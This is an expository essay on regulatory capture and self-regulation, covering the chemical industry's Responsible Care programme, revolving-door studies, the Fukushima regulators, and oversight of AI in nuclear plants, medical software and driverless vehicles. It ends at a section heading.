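In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole industry, since most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. From 1980 to 1990, the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. A careful company could do little about this alone, because another company's accident would harm it too. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

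King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a broad programme with little enforcement. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects from process safety to emergency planning. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. A company could have met this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to verify. By contrast, INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, had twice disclosed its own assessments to the federal regulator.

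The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently violated the programme, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was due partly to reluctance and partly to antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

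Researchers disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Its supporters expected members to learn from each other, adopt new values and feel embarrassed at meetings of chief executives if they fell behind. Sceptics expected some companies to join for the reputation and avoid the expense. King and Lenox compare this risk to a smoke screen. Careless companies are harder to identify when every member displays the same commitments than when companies each respond to public pressure in their own way.

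To test these predictions, King and Lenox used emissions reports from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. King and Lenox found no evidence that it made its members improve faster than other firms.

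The comparison is hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join the association. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). In an earlier version of the study, they explain that one of King and Lenox's models showed members reducing pollution more slowly than non-members. That could mean the programme failed, or that companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help. A second model, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, showed no significant effect, but it relied on the few plants whose membership changed.

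Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed a factor that would affect a company's decision to join Responsible Care without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying, so they used the circumstances of the company's other plants. For example, local pressure to clean up a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. If the pressure in New Jersey has no other effect on the Louisiana plant, a change in pollution there can be attributed to membership. For companies with only one plant, they used other predictors, including whether the company had belonged to the association before the programme began.

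The published study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Plants in the programme raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to statistically equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this difference equals nearly four years of average reductions. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for the size of a plant's operations, rose by 15.1%, so growth in production probably does not explain the result.

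One explanation is the smoke-screen argument, that membership protected companies from criticism and so gave them less reason to spend money on reducing emissions. But if a company paid for improvements in New Jersey by postponing them in Louisiana, the method could wrongly attribute the effect of a budget decision to the programme. The earlier version of the study, with a smaller sample, also found no reduction in pollution intensity, but found an increase in only some of its calculations. The lack of any benefit is therefore better established than the size of the harm.

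A programme that fails to reduce everyday pollution might still prevent disasters, which were the original reason for Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, examined accidents that caused at least one death or three hospital admissions. Later researchers cite this work as evidence that self-regulation can improve members' performance. Companies may have had a stronger motive to prevent accidents, since an explosion destroys the owner's plant while emissions mostly harm other people. More generally, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or even counterproductive.

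Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes without independent certification. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Responsible Care did not require all participants to obtain certification from an independent third party until 2005.

There is good evidence that the industry wanted the programme to forestall law. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that the trade association gave avoiding costly government intervention as one of its reasons for creating Responsible Care. The association also argued that self-regulation could reduce pollution at a lower cost to both society and firms, which would have been a legitimate reason to prefer self-regulation if the programme had worked. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's summary of his work, the researcher Michael Givel used previously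 confidential documents from the association to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

It is less clear that the plan succeeded. In 1990, a year after the programme began, Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act and told the Environmental Protection Agency to set technology standards for hazardous air pollutants, including many that chemical plants emit. Responsible Care may still have weakened or delayed other rules. Showing that it did would require finding a proposal that legislators or officials dropped because they trusted the programme, which the emissions studies were not designed to do.

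## When regulators and firms share careers and assumptions

The chemical industry created Responsible Care partly to win over the public and legislators, but an industry can also influence the officials who regulate it, often without any plan, through the jobs they hope to get, the people they know and the ideas they absorb. An aviation official who expects to apply to an aircraft manufacturer has a selfish reason to go easy on it. A colleague without that ambition may trust the manufacturer's chief engineer because the two once worked together. Another official may sincerely regard a risk as acceptable because the industry's engineers all do. Kwak calls this "cultural capture", though he also counts personal networks among its causes. A ban on taking industry jobs would remove the selfish motive but not the friendships or shared beliefs.

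### The prospect of a later job

Officials who hope for a job at a firm they regulate have a reason to be lenient if firms hire former officials for their contacts or goodwill. If firms hire them for their expertise, officials have a reason to show it by enforcing the rules aggressively. Economists have found evidence of both effects.

The strongest evidence for leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where the examiners who decide on patent applications can earn much more at the law firms that file them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to their future employers, or about 8 to 12 extra patents for every 100 applications.

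This could have an innocent explanation, which the study's model makes clear:

y = θx + η + ε.

Here y is the protection an examiner gives a firm's application and x is how much the examiner wants to work there. The other two terms, η and ε, describe the protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves. η may be related to the wish to work there, while ε is not. Capture means θ is greater than zero. But an examiner who admires a firm's work might both grant its applications and apply for a job there, so y and x could rise together even if θ were zero.

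Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions across firms, and each firm's results across examiners. Examiners could not pick easy applications from firms they liked, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit. Examiners were also more lenient towards firms that did not hire them but had offices in the same postcode as the firm that did. With the strictest controls, these neighbours received about 5 extra patents per 100 applications, more than half the hiring firm's advantage. The effect weakened in years when firms were hiring few examiners. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they tended to find work, but examiners who stayed did not. Admiration for one firm's applications would not easily explain this pattern.

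The favoured patents seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21 to 27% less often. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this proves explicit deals between examiners and firms. A tacit understanding, or a social norm of being kind to possible employers, would produce the same results.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) show the opposite pattern on average. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive. It did not use court victories, because 93% of cases settled.

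deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher while at the SEC. The researchers ranked firms by how many such cases they handled. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a mid-ranked firm, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These lawyers may have been more able, although the results held after the researchers controlled for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving the SEC.

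The study could not include cases that lawyers chose not to bring, where a favour would be easiest to hide. Some outcomes were also weaker among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. The published version, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues' *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), retains both the overall result and these exceptions. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), Cox and Thomas consider the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive.

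The nature of the two agencies' work may explain much of the difference. A patent examiner makes many decisions with little supervision, and people outside the office can't easily recognise a favour. An SEC lawyer opposes a law firm in a public case, so the firm can see how skilled the lawyer is. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also concludes that the merits of such career moves vary between agencies. An inspector who can quietly drop a concern about an aircraft's software is probably more like the patent examiner, but neither study included safety regulators.

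Pay records suggest that future jobs matter to officials well beyond these two agencies. American federal employees face limits on their later work once their base salary passes a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found that salaries bunched just below the threshold, mainly at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials apparently accepted lower pay to avoid the limits.

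Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, which summarises the same research, estimates that stricter limits would reduce the supply of labour to the public sector by only 0.14%. This weakens the common objection that they would deter good recruits, although a small average fall could conceal a shortage of the few specialists a safety agency needs most. The paper also estimates that removing the limits would increase regulators' leniency by almost 3% and reduce firms' compliance costs by about $340 million a year. Those savings may not be a loss to the public, since some rules cost more than they are worth.

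### How officials come to see a risk as the industry does

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that officials are more likely to accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social networks. An industry lawyer might have all three advantages if she attended the same university as the official, earns several times as much, and sends her children to the same school.

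Laboratory and field experiments support the psychology behind this. In one study, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, people made more generous offers to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the labels were effectively random.

It is much harder to show that such preferences change regulation. Kwak describes a visit to a large bank by staff setting up the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. When a bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and turned out to work for the bank's existing regulator. The reply suggests that the official identified with the bank, but it doesn't show that the bank received easier treatment.

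Career patterns can also show which outlooks are rare in an agency. An essay in ProMarket examined lawyers in the SEC's enforcement division and found that no senior or middle manager in January 2020 had worked for the plaintiffs' bar, the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. None of the division's lawyers identified from 2015 had left for traditional plaintiffs' work. The essay suggests this may be an example of cultural capture. The finding is compatible with deHaan and colleagues' results, because an agency whose staff come from and return to the defence side could share that side's assumptions even if every lawyer enforced the law vigorously.

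General-purpose AI policy may be open to the same influence. In 7 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews with policy experts, the expert named industry's status as a channel of influence on American policymakers. But most interviewees did not think industry had already captured the policy.

Cultural capture is difficult to prove because an official's belief that favors the industry may also be reasonable. In the 1990s, a customer sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised the bank, proposed a rule that supported Citibank's position, and the Supreme Court deferred to it. The rule helped banks escape state limits on fees, but Kwak (2016) accepts in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that it could also have made credit cheaper by sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules. He concedes that cultural capture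 is generally hard to prove, because regulatory decisions have too many possible causes and researchers have little data on social ties, such as whose children go to school together.

Officials do not always take the industry's side. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who already want to protect the environment. Engineers who join a nuclear regulator may care just as much about safety, but many will have trained with the industry's engineers and share their confidence in the technology. Japan's regulators had this confidence, and it proved dangerous.

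### What Japan's nuclear regulators knew before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded its emergency generators and electrical equipment. The staff could not keep the fuel cool without power, and three reactors melted down.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima plant, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it. Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission to find out why they had not been ready for the accident. The commission's ten members held 900 hours of hearings and surveyed displaced residents and workers from the plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

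The commission's 2012 report found that TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. They also knew that a wave higher than the plant was designed to withstand could disable the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the reactors. NISA knew that TEPCO had not dealt with these dangers but gave it no specific instructions to do so.

In 2008, TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, up from 5.7 metres in its earlier assessment. The calculation used a forecast by a government research body, which some experts doubted. TEPCO asked a civil engineering society to study the matter further and did not build new defences in the meantime. NISA had known about the general danger for years, but it did not receive TEPCO's most alarming estimate, the 15.7-metre figure, until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

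Japan's handling of the risk of a long power cut is better evidence of shared assumptions. When the country's Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed its design guidelines in 1990, it explicitly ruled out the need to consider a prolonged loss of AC power, according to the Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, a civilian-led group separate from the parliament's inquiry. The parliament's investigators found that the Nuclear Safety Commission later asked the operators to write the justification for leaving this danger out. The operators had an interest in leaving it out, because preparing for a long blackout would have cost them money.

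Operators' measures against accidents more severe than their plants were designed to withstand were also largely voluntary. The Nuclear Safety Commission encouraged such measures in 1992 but did not legally require them. TEPCO worried that new rules would interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it resisted them through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' association. The federation drew out negotiations with regulators, much as the American Petroleum Institute had resisted a compulsory offshore safety system.

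NISA was poorly placed to resist this pressure. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and its officials could move between safety work and other jobs in the ministry. They also had less technical knowledge than the operators. The parliament's commission concluded that because of this imbalance, the industry in effect led its regulator, and it called the result "regulatory capture".

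### Other explanations for the failure

The commission's evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test. Protecting people from a reactor accident was clearly in the public interest, and the utilities deliberately tried to keep precautions voluntary. It is harder to show how much of the regulators' inaction the utilities caused. The Japanese government had promoted nuclear power for decades, and officials who had assured the public that the plants were safe had their own reasons not to reexamine that claim.

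NISA also failed to pass on American measures for keeping reactors cool after a terrorist attack. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident. If NISA never passed them on, TEPCO's opposition cannot explain why they were not adopted. In his preface, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed a bureaucratic mindset in which an official's first duty was to defend his own organisation. This differs from loyalty to the industry, although both can lead an official to avoid bad news.

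A later investigation published by International House of Japan (2022) identifies the same basic problems of risk, governance and leadership in Japan's response to COVID-19. No power company was trying to weaken pandemic preparations, so part of the Fukushima failure may reflect how the Japanese state handled unlikely disasters in general. The Government of Japan's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from the cabinet's own investigation committee, also concludes that TEPCO and NISA prepared too little for tsunamis and severe accidents. This agreement strengthens the case that oversight was weak, but weak oversight can have causes other than capture.

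Japan's Supreme Court raised a different objection in 2022, when it rejected claims for damages against the state. The majority reasoned that even if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on its 2008 calculation, the company would probably have built a seawall too small to stop the 2011 tsunami. One of the four judges dissented, partly because TEPCO could also have made important buildings watertight. The ruling weakens the claim that NISA's inaction caused the meltdowns, but it does not explain why a safety body let operators write the case against preparing for a blackout, a precaution that would have been useful whatever the height of the wave.

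The evidence supports a finding of capture on the voluntary measures and probably on blackouts, but TEPCO's delay in sharing its tsunami estimate looks more like Boeing's handling of MCAS.

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which sits outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. A "no-return rule" restricts its staff from moving back to bodies that promote the industry. Since July 2013, the NRA has required defences against severe accidents, and existing reactors have had to meet the new standards before restarting. Most of the NRA's first employees came from the old agencies, so the new structure could not immediately replace the old assumptions. But in November 2024, the NRA formally refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor, a decision that a regulator with NISA's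 outlook would have been unlikely to make.

### AI in nuclear plants

Nuclear operators now have AI to assess, and few people understand both reactors and machine learning. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) describes work on AI models that help design reactor cores, predict how materials behave under radiation and plan maintenance. Some researchers are developing systems that would run a reactor with few human operators or none. Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian operator, has worked with Microsoft to develop a generative AI tool called ChatOPG.

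These uses carry very different risks. A system that controls a reactor could cause an accident directly, while a tool that summarises reports could cause one only by misleading a person. For example, an engineer could make a dangerous decision by relying on a summary that omits a warning about a pump. Verma and Williams warn that the sector's everyday use of generative AI is poorly documented, so a regulator may not know where to look for such errors.

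Researchers have found few concrete measures to govern AI in nuclear power. The most significant guidance they identified was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI strategic plan for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. The plan classifies levels of automation and sets goals for the agency, but it imposes no duties on operators. American operators in 2026 therefore still depend mainly on general safety rules.

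Under a long-standing provision of those rules, the operator can change a plant or its procedures without the NRC's prior approval if its own evaluation shows that the change stays within set limits. For example, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident covered by the plant's safety analysis. The operator must keep records, and NRC inspectors can review them. A system that took over control of the reactor would almost certainly need prior approval, but the operator might judge that a tool for scheduling pump maintenance does not.

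An inspector reviewing that judgement would need to ask whether the model's data included the rare faults that matter most, and it is unclear how many inspectors could do so. The NRC's plan includes building an AI-proficient workforce and improving its readiness to make decisions about AI, which implies that the agency did not consider itself fully prepared. Verma and Williams report that nobody has documented well who in the nuclear sector has these combined skills, or where the gaps are. They warn of regulatory capture and want independent bodies to build their own expertise.

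A regulator that recruits such specialists will probably compete with operators and AI suppliers for the same small group of people. The prospect of a better-paid job could make these specialists lenient or tough. For patent examiners and SEC lawyers, the effect seems to depend on whether outsiders can see the quality of their work, and the same may be true here. Publishing the technical reasons for approving an AI system would make the quality of that work easier to see, though security rules will limit how much a nuclear regulator can disclose.

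Recruitment alone would not expose an assumption that everyone in the field shares. One such assumption may be that a human operator will catch an AI system's mistakes. Verma and Williams note that nuclear applications often rely on human oversight where formal verification is impractical, and that the value of this oversight depends on whether people trust the system the right amount. A regulator could test the assumption in a control-room simulator by giving operators plausible but wrong advice and measuring how often and how quickly they reject it.

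## Medical software and automated vehicles: what the firm decides for itself

In a nuclear plant, a person can usually still reject an AI tool's advice, but some American robotaxis already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In hospitals, AI software flags scans that suggest a stroke so that a specialist sees them sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before sale, whereas carmakers certify their own vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) steps in afterwards if it finds a problem. In both sectors, officials and legislators have looked for ways to rely more on companies' own controls.

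### Judging the company instead of the product

A maker of medical software may want to release monthly updates to fix security flaws or improve accuracy. The FDA's legal framework for devices dates from 1976, when most devices were hardware and rarely changed after sale. In July 2017, the agency began a pilot called Pre-Cert to test whether it could evaluate a company and then require less information about each of its products. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Roche and Johnson & Johnson.

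FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program* lists four components: an appraisal of the company, a decision on the type of review each product needed, a shorter review before sale, and monitoring of the product in use. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (2022) explains that the second component could have exempted some products from review.

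The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes how the appraisals worked. FDA staff met software and security engineers, clinical specialists, customer service teams and human resources staff. At the lowest level of maturity, a company could show that it followed its written processes. At the highest, it could show cases where its own measurements had led it to improve a device. The FDA collected 250 possible indicators and metrics, such as complaints, defects and rollbacks, in which a company withdraws an update. It found that tracking such indicators over time was more informative than reviewing a company's procedures alone, as Edelman's work on symbolic compliance would predict.

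However, the results were hard to use. FDA reviewers went back to products the agency had already assessed and replaced part of the paperwork with a summary of the company's appraisal. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered. The FDA concluded that reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company had passed, which they would accept without further inquiry, or a detailed report they could study in depth. Only the bare statement saves much time, and reviewers can rely on it only if they trust the appraisal completely.

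The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 mainly for legal reasons. It could formally try the approach only on new types of low- and moderate-risk device, and the pilot had few of these. Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies it had never appraised. It could not demand more information than the law already required, and it struggled to compare what the companies volunteered. It had also limited the pilot to nine participants because a US agency needs White House approval to ask ten or more companies identical questions. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who felt vindicated, having warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority.

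New legislation would not solve the other main problem, which is that an appraisal of a company can miss flaws in its devices. The FDA found that a company appraisal could not replace the review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and it could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A company with excellent engineers and honest managers can still train a skin-cancer model on too few images of dark skin, and an appraisal of its management may never reveal the shortage.

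Pre-Cert could have led to capture by turning company practice into the public standard, since the FDA drew many of its indicators from the companies in the pilot. There is little sign that this happened. Every product in the pilot still went through the ordinary review, and the agency published the limits of the idea. It still thinks that a good appraisal could reduce the number of individual reviews, if Congress allowed it. That is reasonable, because reviewing the same company's testing process for every product takes staff time that the FDA could spend on clinical evidence.

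### Updates approved in advance

In December 2022, Congress authorised a narrower arrangement, the predetermined change control plan. The maker of an AI device submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the two together. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new application.

Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Its plan might let it retrain the model on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it finds enough of the bleeds in a set of test scans. If the company also wants to detect strokes caused by clots, it must submit a new application to the FDA because that would be a new use.

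The company's freedom depends on the details of the protocol. Suppose the approved version finds 95% of bleeds, and each update may do up to one percentage point worse than the version it replaces. After five updates, the software could find only 90% without breaching the protocol. If the protocol compared every update with the original version instead, the figure could not fall below 94%. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If the company trains 20 inadequate versions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

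The FDA still sees the plan, the original test results and reports of serious harm, and its inspectors can ask for the company's records. It no longer sees the evidence for each update before the update reaches patients. As in aircraft certification, company employees judge whether the product passes, but the FDA approves the test beforehand. The agency is most vulnerable to company influence when it approves that test, because the company knows far better which scans are easy for its model. There is little public evidence on whether makers have exploited this. The plans are recent, and the FDA does not routinely publish the results of individual updates.

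Keeping an old version can also be dangerous. If a hospital replaces its scanners and the software begins to miss bleeds, a months-long review of the fix leaves patients relying on the faulty version. A plan that specifies the test in advance lets the company correct the fault quickly and still gives the FDA a say in what counts as a correction.

### Decision support outside the FDA's control

Some medical software never reaches the FDA. In 2016, Congress excluded certain "clinical decision support" software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the criteria, which include that the software must not analyse medical images or signals and must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's records might qualify, but the brain-scan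 software would not.

Excluded software does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after sale, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes. The table compares excluded software with FDA-regulated software.

| Product | FDA review before sale | When the maker changes it | Maker must report serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI device without a change control plan | Usually | New application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which the maker judges first | Yes |
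| AI device with a change control plan | Yes, including the plan | No new application for changes within the plan | Yes |
| Excluded decision-support software | No | No application | No |

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on which software it regulates as a medical device. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define the phrase. The maker therefore decides, at least at first, whether its product needs review. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports similar leniency for certain prediction software and describes the changes as a move towards deregulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical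 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift, because the guidance keeps many existing policies.

The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Critics had no formal chance to object, and there are no public comments to show what companies wanted. But the FDA's commissioner openly said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation, and an administration that carries out its declared policy has not necessarily given in to an industry.

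There is better evidence that industry influenced the 2016 law. IBM, which was selling a medical version of its Watson AI system, lobbied Congress for years to keep such software outside the FDA's control, according to a 2017 investigation by the news site STAT. To show that this was capture, a critic would also have to show that the exclusion harms the public on balance. Defenders of the exclusion argue that it gets useful tools to doctors sooner and that a doctor who can see the software's reasoning can reject a bad recommendation.

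Flaws in medical software can go unnoticed without outside review. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, sold hundreds of American hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA had not reviewed the model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic disputed the analysis and later overhauled the model. A university hospital with its own data scientists could find the problem, but a small hospital would have had little choice except to trust Epic's figures.

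### Carmakers that certify themselves

Since the 1960s, American carmakers have certified that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a design before sale, but it can test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. This works well for brakes, because the standard sets a stopping distance and anyone with a test track can check the maker's claim. No federal standard yet covers how an automated vehicle should drive. A company that installs its software in a car with ordinary controls therefore has to certify the brakes and lamps, but not how the software drives.

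Under this system, some faults are discovered only once the cars are in traffic. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 and suspended motorway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services.

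A company that certifies its own compliance also gets to interpret the rules first. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox certified in 2022 that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the federal standards. NHTSA began investigating that claim in 2023. It closed the case in August 2025, when it exempted the vehicle for demonstration rides and Zoox agreed to remove its statements of compliance. In July 2026, NHTSA allowed commercial use, with exemptions from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers and rear visibility. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) notes that the agency kept the power to authorise Zoox's operations in stages. NHTSA did challenge the company, which is evidence against capture. But it took more than two years to settle a dispute about visible equipment, and a driving model's decisions are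 much harder to inspect.

Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, most of them in crashes that involve human error. The argument for letting companies move quickly is that, if automated vehicles are safer, every year of delay means more deaths. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The researchers work for the company, and estimating the human crash rate involves many judgements. But the study used crash data that Waymo has to file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of it. Those checks depend on complete crash reports, and a rival company had already shown that the reports could be incomplete.

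### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to a law firm that the company later hired to investigate. Cruise's staff tried to show officials the full video but had trouble with the internet connection, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also left it out. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not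 find that employees had set out to mislead officials in the meetings. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report to influence a federal investigation.

| Authority | Action against Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty in 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting duties, September 2024 |
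| Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine in a deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 |

The three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The permit suspension did far more damage. Cruise took its whole American fleet off the road within days, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. California could suspend the permit after 22 days because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate, while NHTSA had issued no comparable permit to withdraw.

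Like Boeing's silence about MCAS, the omission suggests that Cruise expected a regulator to object. It is also evidence that NHTSA depended on the company for its facts. There is no sign that the agency wanted to ignore the problem, and it opened an investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians within about two weeks of the crash.

### Changes to crash reporting

A 2021 NHTSA order required Cruise to file those reports. The order gives the agency a running public record of how competing systems fail, which FDA-style approval would not. According to NHTSA's data page, companies must report a crash if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused, for example, a death, an airbag deployment or an injury to a pedestrian.

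The agency relaxed the order from June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2025). They don't have to report an automated vehicle's crash that causes less than $1,000 of damage unless it meets another criterion (Automotive Service Association, 2025). They also no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

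None of these changes would have excused Cruise, whose offence was to leave out a fact it knew. A longer deadline may produce more complete first reports, and duplicate reports had made the data harder to use. But a longer deadline also delays the warning when a fleet has a dangerous fault, and the $1,000 threshold excludes some minor collisions from the reports, which can reveal a fault before it injures someone.

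Industry wanted a much larger change. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended abolishing the reporting requirement, a rule Tesla opposed. Some people publicly speculated that NHTSA would do so, but the order's basic structure survived, according to Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. A modest relaxation in the direction a company is known to favor is not enough to show capture, especially when the regulator refused the main request.

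### Who writes the driving standards

NHTSA now plans to fill the gap in its standards. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency would define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with objective tests, and aimed to finish before the end of Trump's term. If it succeeds, manufacturers would certify driving against objective tests, more like the way they certify brakes. NHTSA is removing old rules faster than it is writing these new ones. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for driverless vehicles in June 2026. In the same week, it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme called AV STEP, which would have required participants to obtain independent assessments of their safety processes.

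NHTSA is funding the research behind the new standards through ASCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE, the engineers' standards body. Hunton, a law firm with clients in the industry, described this as the industry's opportunity "to define standards for NHTSA rather than wait for NHTSA to impose them". The American Petroleum Institute's texts became offshore drilling rules in the same way. ASCEND has not yet produced a standard, so no one can yet judge whether its standards will serve the public interest. NHTSA also has good reason to want the companies' data, since few other organisations have operated driverless vehicles over millions of miles.

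### Safety cases in Congress and at the United Nations

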